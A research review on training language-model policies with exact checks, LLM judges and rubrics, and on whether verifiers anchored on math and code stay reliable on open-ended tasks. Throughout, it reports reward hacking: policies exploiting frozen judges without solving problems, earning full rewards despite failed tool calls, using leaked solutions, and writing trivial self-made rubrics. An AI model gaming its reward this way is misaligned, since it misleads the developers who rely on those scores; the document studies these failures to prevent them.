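Shen, Tu and Wang (2026) may have run into this problem in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*. They trained small models with exact checks on labelled math problems and a frozen language-model judge on unlabelled ones. The judge's reward depended on how much more probable "Yes" was than "No" when it decided whether a solution was correct. In some runs, the policy kept exploiting the judge on unlabelled problems even though its rewards on labelled problems looked reasonable. The researchers report using countermeasures in one setting, with labelled problems from GSM8K and unlabelled ones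 from GSM-Plus, a collection of altered GSM8K problems. They told the policy to show its reasoning and gave no judge reward to programs shorter than four lines.

Exact checks had half of the total weight in that setting, so the share of known answers wasn't small. The pattern fits a policy that treats problems with known answers differently from the rest, but Shen and colleagues didn't test whether the policy could tell them apart. Drawing the known-answer problems at random from the same collection as the rest would make them harder to recognize, but this is possible only if some problems of every type have known answers.

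### Where exact checks prevented a judge from being exploited

In other runs, the exact checks did prevent collapse. Shen and colleagues trained two small models on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, with about 3,000 labelled problems and 385,000 unlabelled ones from another collection. The models answered by writing short programs. Besides the judge, the researchers tried a reranker, a separate model trained to estimate whether a math solution is correct. In the combined runs, the exact checks had half the weight.

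| Reward | Galactica-125M | CodeGen-350M |
|---|---|---|
| Exact checks only | 40.1% | 41.4% |
| Judge only | 44.5% | Collapsed |
| Judge and exact checks | 47.0% | 41.8% |
| Reranker only | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| Reranker and exact checks | 42.8% | 43.2% |

Three of the four runs without exact checks collapsed, and none of the runs with them did. In one response that exploited the judge, the policy wrote no program and still got a high score. The judge's weights never changed, so the known answers must have worked through the policy's own reward, as in the threshold model, rather than by correcting the judge.

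Shen and colleagues also varied the share of labelled prompts when training Qwen3-0.6B on harder competition problems. The table shows accuracy averaged over 32 attempts at each of the 30 problems in a year's AIME.

| Share of labelled prompts | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.5% | 18.3% | 13.0% |
| 10% | 16.7% | 20.7% | 15.2% |
| 50% | 11.3% | 16.9% | 11.9% |
| 90% | 15.4% | 19.1% | 14.9% |
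| 100% | 10.7% | 15.1% | 11.0% |

The 10% share did best on all three tests, but there is no clear trend. Accuracy was lower at 50% than at either 10% or 90%, which is hard to explain except by differences between individual runs. The run with no labelled prompts didn't collapse, so this experiment doesn't show how many known answers it takes to prevent collapse.

### What a small labelled set adds

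*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that some combinations of model and subject tolerate a moderate share of wrong labels. With no known answers, only math-specialized models improved in long runs, and only when a majority vote set the reward.

Adding labelled problems doesn't necessarily make the unlabelled ones useful. In *TraPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model on 1,000 labelled problems and 3,000 unlabelled ones, so a quarter had known answers. Trained on the labelled problems alone, the model averaged 39.4% on six math tests. Adding the unlabelled problems with rewards for majority agreement or confidence gave averages between 39.2% and 40.0%, depending on the method.

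The labels were more useful when Yang and colleagues also used them to choose which unlabelled problems to train on. For each unlabelled problem, they tracked the share of answers that matched the majority during training. They compared this record with the average record of correct answers on labelled problems, and trained on the unlabelled problems whose records were most similar. This raised the average score to 42.6%, close to the 43.1% from training on 4,000 labelled problems.

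Plain mixing was less reliable when the labelled problems were all math and the unlabelled ones all came from other subjects. With three of the four reward methods, accuracy on the non-math tests was lower than when the math problems were also unlabelled.

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes R-Few, a self-play system that used even fewer labels. One copy of a model, the challenger, writes questions, and another, the solver, answers them. A majority vote decides which answer to each new question is treated as correct. The challenger sees zero to five human-labelled examples before it writes, and the solver trains on both human-labelled and generated questions. The human-labelled examples came from WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 web questions. The table gives averages on nine math and general reasoning tests.

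| Human-labelled examples | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.9% | 49.9% |
| None (R-Zero, an earlier self-play system) | 48.2% | 53.7% |
| About 2,300 (1% of WebInstruct) | 49.9% | 55.1% |
| About 11,600 (5% of WebInstruct) | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| All 232,000 (General-Reasoner, a supervised system) | 54.3% | 56.0% |

The human examples also seemed to limit drift in the questions. Without them, a measure of the questions' variety fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 steps. It later recovered, but mainly because the questions became extremely long. In R-Few, variety and length stayed stable.

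The 1% and 5% are shares of WebInstruct, not of the training prompts. The solver trained for 100 steps with a batch size of 512. If each batch contained 512 questions and the solver saw each of the 11,600 examples once, those examples would make up 23% of its training questions. R-Few also differs from R-Zero in other ways. For the larger model, removing the step that selects questions of medium difficulty lowered its math score by 1.9 points, more than half of R-Few's lead over R-Zero. These results therefore don't show that 1% of the training prompts would be enough.

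Researchers have studied similar questions in models trained without reinforcement learning. In pseudo-labelling, a model trains on its own predictions as if they were true labels. Arazo and colleagues reported in 2020 that image classifiers were less likely to reinforce their own mistakes if every batch contained a minimum number of truly labelled images. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained language models on text generated by their predecessors, and found only a minor decline in performance when they kept 10% of the original data in each round. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that models avoided collapse when synthetic data was added to the original data instead of replacing it, even though the share of real data shrank every round. All these models learned by imitation and had no reward to exploit, so the shares don't apply directly to joint training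 with a verifier.

### Why filtering problems can matter more than rewards

A known answer helps only if the problem has a single, stable answer. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base to write short Python programs and predict what those programs print. A filter admitted a program to the training data only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice.

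A prediction was rewarded either for exactly matching the program's output or according to the share of the 16 predictions that agreed with it. The reward for writing a program was higher the more often the model's predictions were wrong, judged against either the real output or the output the model had claimed when it wrote the program. The researchers repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial language where every valid program outputs exactly one whole number.

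| Filter | Reward for predictions | Reward for programs based on | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Exact check | Real output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | Real output | 67% | 63% |
| On | Agreement | Claimed output | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Exact check | Real output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Exact check | Claimed output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Agreement | Real output | 0.2% | 38% |
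| Off | Agreement | Claimed output | 0.7% | 18% |

Before training, accuracy was about 14% in Python and 53% in the artificial language. With the filter on, every run improved, even when predictions were rewarded only for agreement. With the filter off, every Python run collapsed, including those with an exact check on every prediction. The model had started to write programs whose outputs could vary, for example with the random order in which Python stores some data. The model learns little from an exact check against such an output. In the artificial language, where outputs can't vary, the unfiltered runs with exact checks stayed close to their starting accuracy.

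The filter runs every program, so it adds outside information about which problems are sound. The known answers in RLME instead add information about which solutions are right. With the filter off, training with agreement rewards collapsed sooner when the model was rewarded for programs based on their real output. Pu and colleagues explain that this reward led to clean, well-structured problems, and that predictions for these problems quickly converged on a shared wrong answer.

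They also let the filter leak, admitting a fixed share of the programs it should have rejected. In these runs, predictions were rewarded for agreement. At a leak rate of 5%, the gap between agreement and true accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on test problems of the same kind fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% at a leak rate of 20%, but only 0.4% at 40%.

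The exact threshold is uncertain. In another run, the filter was strict for 150 steps and then leaked at 5%. Accuracy at step 500 was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% for a run that stayed strict. That is much worse than the result for a 5% leak from the start, although a late leak should do less harm. Separate runs at the same leak rate may therefore differ widely.

### Holding out known answers to measure drift

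Developers can also use known answers to check whether the verifier is drifting, if they keep some of them out of training. Such a check is necessary because, as Moya and colleagues proved, the training record alone can't reveal errors the verifier has accepted. A problem held out for this purpose is called a probe. The policy answers it, and the verifier judges the answer without seeing the solution. A rule-based checker then marks both the answer and the verdict, but these marks never affect training.

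Suppose the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers early in a run and 15% later. To detect the change, developers compare two samples of n wrong answers each. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between the two rates varies by chance, is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two false-positive rates. With 200 wrong answers in each sample, the standard error is √(0.09/200 + 0.1275/200), or about 0.033. The rise of 0.05 is only 1.5 standard errors, below the usual cutoff of 1.96. A test with that cutoff would detect the rise only about a third of the time. With 800 wrong answers in each sample, the standard error is about 0.0165, the rise is 3 standard errors, and the test would detect it about 86% of the time.

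The 800 must be wrong answers, since right ones provide no information about false positives. If the policy solves 80% of the probes, it has to answer about 4,000 to produce 800 wrong ones. Sampling many answers to the same problem is less effective than sampling answers to different problems, because a verifier that accepts one wrong answer to a problem is likely to accept similar ones. With eight wrong answers per problem and a correlation of 0.3 between the verdicts on them, the variance is 1 + 7 × 0.3 = 3.1 times as high, so 800 answers provide only about as much information as 260 independent ones.

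The answers should come from the current policy. A fixed set of old answers shows whether the verifier itself has changed, but it doesn't include new kinds of wrong answers, like those that Zhou's frozen judge accepted as correct.

The probes should also resemble the prompts on which the verifier's judgement determines the reward. In Pu and colleagues' experiment, a broad average would have hidden the collapse. When the filter leaked at 40%, average accuracy on a broad set of tests was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%, but accuracy on problems like those used in training had already fallen to 0.4%.

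## Whether anchoring on math and code carries over to open-ended tasks

Developers who train a verifier on known answers usually also want to trust it on essays and advice, where no program can correct it. Moonshot, for example, intends the updates Kimi K2 gets from checkable tasks to improve its judgement of open-ended responses. The evidence on whether this works is mostly indirect. Training on math helps a verifier judge code, but it does little to improve the verifier's agreement with human preferences.

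### Why practice on math might or might not help

Judging a math solution takes skills that judging open-ended answers also requires. The verifier has to keep track of the question, detect steps that don't follow and ignore a confident tone. An essay on rent control can also contradict itself or draw a conclusion that its evidence doesn't support, and advice can fail to account for a condition in the request. Exact labels are easy to produce for math, so a verifier could train on far more math examples than people could label for essays. If the same weights do the checking in both cases, training on math should improve the verifier's judgment of open-ended answers.

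The training loss doesn't require a verifier that is accurate on math and code to be accurate on open-ended tasks. A verifier can recognize a math problem from its first line, so it can apply a different standard to essays. It could accept 2% of wrong math answers and 90% of poor essays and still have a very low loss on its known-answer examples, because none of them are essays. If the model also writes its own labels for essays, those labels will tend to reinforce the verifier's leniency.

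Under GRPO, a lenient verifier does damage when it excuses a flaw that only some answers have, such as flattery, because the policy can learn to produce that flaw. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), policies exploited verifiers that tended to accept answers, while verifiers that tended to reject them only weakened the training signal. Those experiments used a 4-billion-parameter model and a narrow family of tasks about permission rules.

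The disagreement comes down to the sign of one quantity. Let g_math and g_essay be the gradients of the verifier's loss on math and on essays. By a standard approximation, which Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, apply to training on several domains, a small step on math changes the essay loss by about

−η (g_essay · g_math),

where η is the learning rate. If g_math is (2, 1) and g_essay is (1, 1), the product is 3, so practice on math also improves the judging of essays. If g_essay is (1, −2), the product is zero and the practice has no effect. If it is (−1, 0), the product is −2 and the practice makes the judging of essays worse. The training loop can't measure g_essay accurately without trusted labels for essays, so researchers have to look for transfer on separate test sets.

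### How math practice affected other kinds of judging

Su and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to compare two answers and explain its choice. They used GRPO and rewarded the model for choosing the answer labeled as better. They started with math pairs alone, then added other kinds of pairs. The table shows accuracy on three parts of RewardBench.

| Training pairs | Math | Code | Safety |
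|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 86.8% | 71.9% |
| Math | 96.4% | 91.6% | 68.9% |
| Math and code | 94.0% | 93.4% | 68.0% |
| Math, code and safety | 92.6% | 93.8% | 82.2% |

Training on math pairs alone raised the verifier's accuracy on code by 4.8 points but didn't help on safety, where the verifier must decide whether an answer assists with something harmful or refuses a harmless request. Safety accuracy fell by 3 points, compared with a 10-point gain in math, though the fall is only 22 of 740 pairs and could be due to chance. Safety accuracy rose only when the training data included safety pairs.

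Su and colleagues' training made the judges much better at math but hardly better at chat, which none of the training pairs covered. The untrained model chose the better chat answer 59.4% of the time, and the model trained with GRPO on all three domains did so 58.1% of the time. Their method, which trains a separate judge for each domain and then teaches one model to imitate all three, reached 61.0%. Each trained model differed from the untrained one by only five or six of the 387 comparisons. On creative writing, their method beat the GRPO-trained model by 5.3 points when the judge had to find the best of several answers, but trailed it by 2.8 points when there were only two.

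Other verifiers show a similar gap between reasoning and writing. *RMGAP* (2026) tests judges on diverse preferences. In its results, one verifier that writes out its judgement scored 65.7% on reasoning and 62.4% on writing, and another scored 41.8% and 33.0%. A reward model that outputs only a number did slightly better on writing (67.7%) than on reasoning (65.9%). The gap may come from the length of the writing samples, which averaged 1,454 tokens, rather than from the verifiers' training.

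A verifier's narrow training may not carry over even to harder math. According to *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), when answers were difficult to compare, a general-purpose language model was a better source of reward than verifiers fine-tuned to match final answers. But the general-purpose model in the training comparison had about 120 billion parameters and the fine-tuned verifier had 1.5 billion, so the difference in size may explain the advantage.

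### Better reasoning or better judgement

If practice on math helped a verifier judge essays, the cause could be better general reasoning. Training the model to solve problems would then help as much as training it to judge answers. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide a useful comparison in *J1*, although they didn't train on math alone.

Two Llama models were trained as judges using GRPO, with a reward for choosing the better answer in each of 22,000 synthetic pairs. About 5,000 pairs came from MATH, with a wrong solution as the worse answer. The other 17,000 came from WildChat, a collection of real user requests. For these, a language model altered the request, and its answer to the altered version served as the worse answer.

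The table compares J1 with Llama models trained on 800,000 reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1. Those models were trained to reason but not specifically to judge. The human-preference test contains 10,200 pairs of answers that people ranked. The correctness test uses problems with known answers. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs, a verdict counts as correct only if the judge chooses the right answer in both orders of presentation.

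| Model | Human preference | Correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 56.4% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Llama 8B with reasoning training | 59.4% | 58.4% | 30.5% |
| J1 8B | 60.3% | 59.2% | 42.0% |
| Llama 70B | 65.9% | 65.7% | 48.6% |
| Llama 70B with reasoning training | 66.1% | 71.1% | 46.0% |
| J1 70B | 66.3% | 72.9% | 60.0% |

The larger J1 model gained 7.2 points on correctness. It gained only 0.4 points on agreement with human preferences, less than the test's standard error, even though more than three-quarters of its training pairs came from open-ended requests. The smaller model gained 3.9 points on agreement with human preferences, but reasoning training alone produced a gain of 3.0.

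Training on judging helped on JudgeBench, where J1 raised scores by about 10 points and reasoning training slightly lowered them. Part of J1's gain probably reflects consistency, since J1 was trained on every pair in both orders.

The RewardBench results are more favorable to transfer. The larger J1 model improved from 77.4% to 90.1% on difficult chat questions and from 77.6% to 91.9% on safety. DeepSeek-R1 scored lower than J1 on both, at 83.6% and 86.4%, but higher on reasoning, at 97.4% to J1's 94.9%. Practice at judging can therefore improve open-ended judgement in ways that stronger reasoning doesn't. However, Whitehouse and colleagues used the overall RewardBench score to choose which version of their model to report, which favors J1 on that benchmark. They also didn't train a judge on the math pairs alone, so the gains may come from the WildChat pairs.

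Neither SPARK nor URPO settles whether anchoring on math and code carries over to open-ended tasks. SPARK's exercises came only from checkable problems, but its average judging scores gave math extra weight. URPO's score on difficult chat rose almost as much with open-ended prompts as with math.

Yin and colleagues tested whether a broader range of known answers helps with open-ended tasks, though for policies, not verifiers. They trained a policy on 5,000 questions from many subjects, mostly science and engineering but also business and history, and used a small model to compare each final answer with the reference. The policy scored 35.1% on AlpacaEval, compared with 61.2% for the policy trained on chat prompts with a reward model. Another model trained on 46 times as many questions of this kind scored 30.3%. Known answers from more subjects taught the policies to reason, but they didn't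 replace a reward for the qualities that people look for in conversation.

### A collapse alongside execution-checked tasks

Known answers could also protect open-ended tasks by discouraging the policy from exploiting its reward. In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a run in which this didn't happen. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to repair code, operate a computer terminal and do office work with email, calendars and documents. Automated tests checked the code and terminal tasks. For office work, the reward combined program checks with the verdict of a separate language model, which wasn't trained during the run.

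That grading was too lenient about invalid tool calls, the commands the policy uses to read an email or change a calendar. In one attempt at step 93, the system rejected 90 calls over 144 turns, yet the attempt earned the full reward of 1. Two steps later, all 256 office attempts in the training data contained rejected calls, and 94% of turns had errors. In a typical failure, the policy kept writing "param" where the format required "parameter", so the tool never ran. Eventually the policy could no longer do the tasks, and the reward collapsed.

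Zhang and colleagues tightened the grading so that only successful calls counted towards completing a task. They then needed three repairs, each time restarting from a checkpoint before the damage:

1. From step 70, each malformed call cost 0.1 points, with a minimum reward of zero. Performance deteriorated again by step 146.
2. From step 130, they cut the limit on an attempt from 150 turns to 50 and halved its token budget. The reward collapsed again at step 187.
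3. From step 170, the first malformed call ended the attempt with a reward of zero. Training then stayed stable until at least step 270.

The first repair may have been too weak because the reward could not fall below zero. Ten errors were enough to reduce a perfect score to zero, so an attempt with ten errors earned the same reward as one with 90. The final repair gave the policy a reason to avoid even one error. It also worked in the office tasks, because a program could check the format of every call even when the result was hard to judge.

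The code and terminal tasks made the policy better at office work. In a separate comparison, mixed training reached 80.3% on an office benchmark, compared with 76.5% for training on the same number of office tasks alone. But these gains didn't make the grader stricter. A policy can easily tell an email task from a terminal task, so it can follow the rules of one and exploit the grading of the other. The execution checks could be exploited too. In an early mixed run, 43% of the rewarded attempts in another coding environment had used leaked copies of the solution.

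A later experiment suggests that checkable tasks can contribute to a collapse. Starting from the end of the first training stage, Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of combining office work with three kinds of coding and terminal tasks. When each update used only one kind of task, the office reward fell to zero by step 25. When every update included all four kinds, the office reward stayed stable. They suggest that three updates in a row on other tasks changed how the policy used its tools, and that including office tasks in every update counteracted this. In that case, the office tasks' own reward prevented the collapse.

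These results are evidence against the idea that exact rewards on one task protect a weak judge on another. They don't test whether training the judge on known answers would have made it stricter, because the judge never changed. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, also describes a failed attempt to mix prompts scored by a judge (70%) with prompts scored by a checker (30%).

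### Anchors taken from open-ended tasks

Developers can avoid relying on transfer if they find anchors in the open-ended tasks themselves. J1, for example, alters a request and labels an answer to the altered version as the worse answer to the original. That label is very likely to be correct whatever the topic, so nobody has to rank the two answers. Such labels train the verifier to check whether an answer addresses the request, but they provide little training in judging which of two relevant essays is better.

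A written list of criteria can make finer distinctions. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think-with-Rubrics*, trained a policy to write its own rubric before its answer. The reward is

R = 0.3G + 0.5S + 0.2F,

where G is the answer's score on a reference rubric and S is its score on the policy's own rubric. Explicit requirements count twice as much as general principles in both scores. F depends on the length of the policy's rubric. It is 1 for ten criteria and falls to zero for five or fifteen, which discourages the policy from writing one or two easy criteria.

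This limits the number of criteria but not how easy they are. Suppose an answer scores 0.7 on the reference rubric and 0.8 on ten demanding criteria that the policy wrote. Its reward is 0.21 + 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.81. If the policy writes ten trivial criteria instead and meets them all, the reward rises to 0.91. Trivial criteria therefore raise the reward unless they lower the answer's score on the reference rubric by at least a third of a point. The reference rubric is the only outside anchor on quality, and it has less weight than the policy's own criteria.

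The method beat training on the reference rubrics alone by an average of 3.9 points on three instruction-following tests. Yu and colleagues found that the reference rubrics also improved the policy's rubrics. Training on only the policy's rubrics worked about as well as training on only the reference rubrics, but the best results came after about 90 steps, which may be too early for drift to appear.

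Rubrics still depend on models. The reference rubrics came from OpenRubrics, a dataset made with an automated rubric generator, and an 8-billion-parameter verifier checked whether each answer met them. The verifier was trained on a larger model's judgements, after Yu and colleagues removed those that disagreed with the dataset's preference labels. Its verdicts were 93.2% accurate. The rubrics are fixed during training, but the policy can still exploit the verifier's mistakes in applying them.

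*Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* trains a model to write a rubric for each question without using reference rubrics. A small frozen judge uses the rubric to compare two of the policy's answers, and the rubric writer gets a reward of 1 if the judge ranks them correctly and 0 otherwise. A replay buffer supplies earlier answers to compare with current ones. Alternating updates to the rubric writer and the policy gave an average score of 69.5 on 12 benchmarks, compared with 66.7 for rubrics written by GPT-4.1.

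This isn't strictly an anchor, because every pair comes from the policy's own answers. If the procedure for ordering the pairs favors long answers, the rubrics will too. The benchmarks cover reasoning, code, knowledge and instruction following. The learned rubrics work by turning a solution into criteria that a weak judge can check, but a poem has no solution to turn into criteria.

A third approach judges a critic by whether its advice leads to a better draft. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) had a critic comment on a draft and the policy revise the draft in response. A judge model saw the request, draft, comment and revision, and gave a score from 1 to 10 for whether the comment identified a real weakness, whether the policy followed it and whether that aspect of the draft improved. They used these scores to train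 the critic with GRPO, and used DPO to train the policy to prefer improved revisions to the original drafts.

This should rule out some undeserved credit, such as a high score for a vague comment when a capable policy improved the draft anyway. The policy's score on WritingBench, a writing benchmark, rose from 72.3 to 76.7, and the trained 8-billion-parameter critic worked better than an untrained one with 120 billion parameters. But a model still judges whether a revision is better. If that judge gives higher scores to detailed writing, the critic can learn to request more detail and the policy to add it, and both will appear to improve.

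| Anchor | What developers need | What it covers | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact checks | Problems with answers or tests | Math, code and checkable constraints | A program |
| Altered requests, as in J1 | A model to alter requests and answer them | Most requests, but only obvious failures | The way the pair was made |
| Reference rubrics, as in *Think-with-Rubrics* | A rubric for every prompt and a verifier | Tasks that split into criteria | Models that write and apply the rubrics |
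| Pairs of the policy's own answers | A small frozen judge | Tested mainly on reasoning, code, knowledge and instructions | The procedure that orders the pairs |
| Revisions, as in Kim and colleagues' work | A revision and a verdict for every comment | Creative writing and research reports | A judge model |
| Human rankings | People's time | Any task that people can judge | People |

The anchors that cover the subtlest differences in quality also depend most on the opinion of a model or a person. Developers could combine different kinds of anchors, for example by using many altered requests and human rankings of a small sample of difficult pairs.

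### An experiment that could settle the question

A direct test would vary only how much math the verifier learns to judge. The policy and verifier should have separate weights, so that the verifier's math training can affect the policy only through the verifier's scores. The policy would answer the same mixture of math and open-ended prompts in every run, with exact rewards for math and the verifier's scores as rewards for the rest.

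In four runs, math answers marked by the checker would make up 0%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the verifier's training data. The rest would be open-ended answers that the models label themselves. Every run would train the verifier on the same number of tokens, because with equal numbers of examples, the runs with more math would use more computation if math answers were longer.

Adding math also reduces the number of self-made labels, which could reduce drift even if nothing transfers. A fifth run would therefore use 50% math but train the verifier to solve the problems instead of judging answers. It would have as few self-made labels as the other 50% run and would also show the effect of better reasoning. A sixth run would replace the math with human rankings of open-ended answers, to show how much an anchor from open-ended tasks achieves.

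At regular intervals, each policy would write pairs of answers to new open-ended prompts. People would choose the better answer without knowing which run or step it came from or what the verifier had decided. Some pairs should include a planted flaw, such as flattery or an ignored condition, to test the verifier for leniency. Results for argumentative essays, advice and fiction should be reported separately, because practice on math may help only where an answer contains claims or reasoning to check.

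This would take many human judgements. If verifiers agree with people about 70% of the time, a test with 800 pairs per run would detect a true difference of 5 points between two runs only about 59% of the time, compared with about 87% for 1,600 pairs. At the larger size, measuring six runs five times each would need 48,000 human comparisons, before any repeats with different random seeds. A stronger judge model, like the gold-standard judge in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), could score additional checkpoints cheaply, but it might share the verifier's biases.

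People should also compare the policies' answers across runs, because a verifier's accuracy doesn't fully determine how useful it is for training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a study of reward models for writing, found that a reward model's accuracy on familiar kinds of answers did not by itself predict how well a policy would learn from it. Some partly trained reward models worked better than the finished ones.

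The runs must last long enough for the verifier trained without math to drift, because otherwise the known answers have nothing to prevent. If that verifier's agreement with people falls while the verifiers that judge math stay accurate, known answers do help on open-ended tasks. If the verifier that only solves math holds up equally well, better reasoning is enough to explain the benefit. But if all the math-trained verifiers stay accurate on math and still drift on essays, they have learned to be strict only where a checker could correct them.
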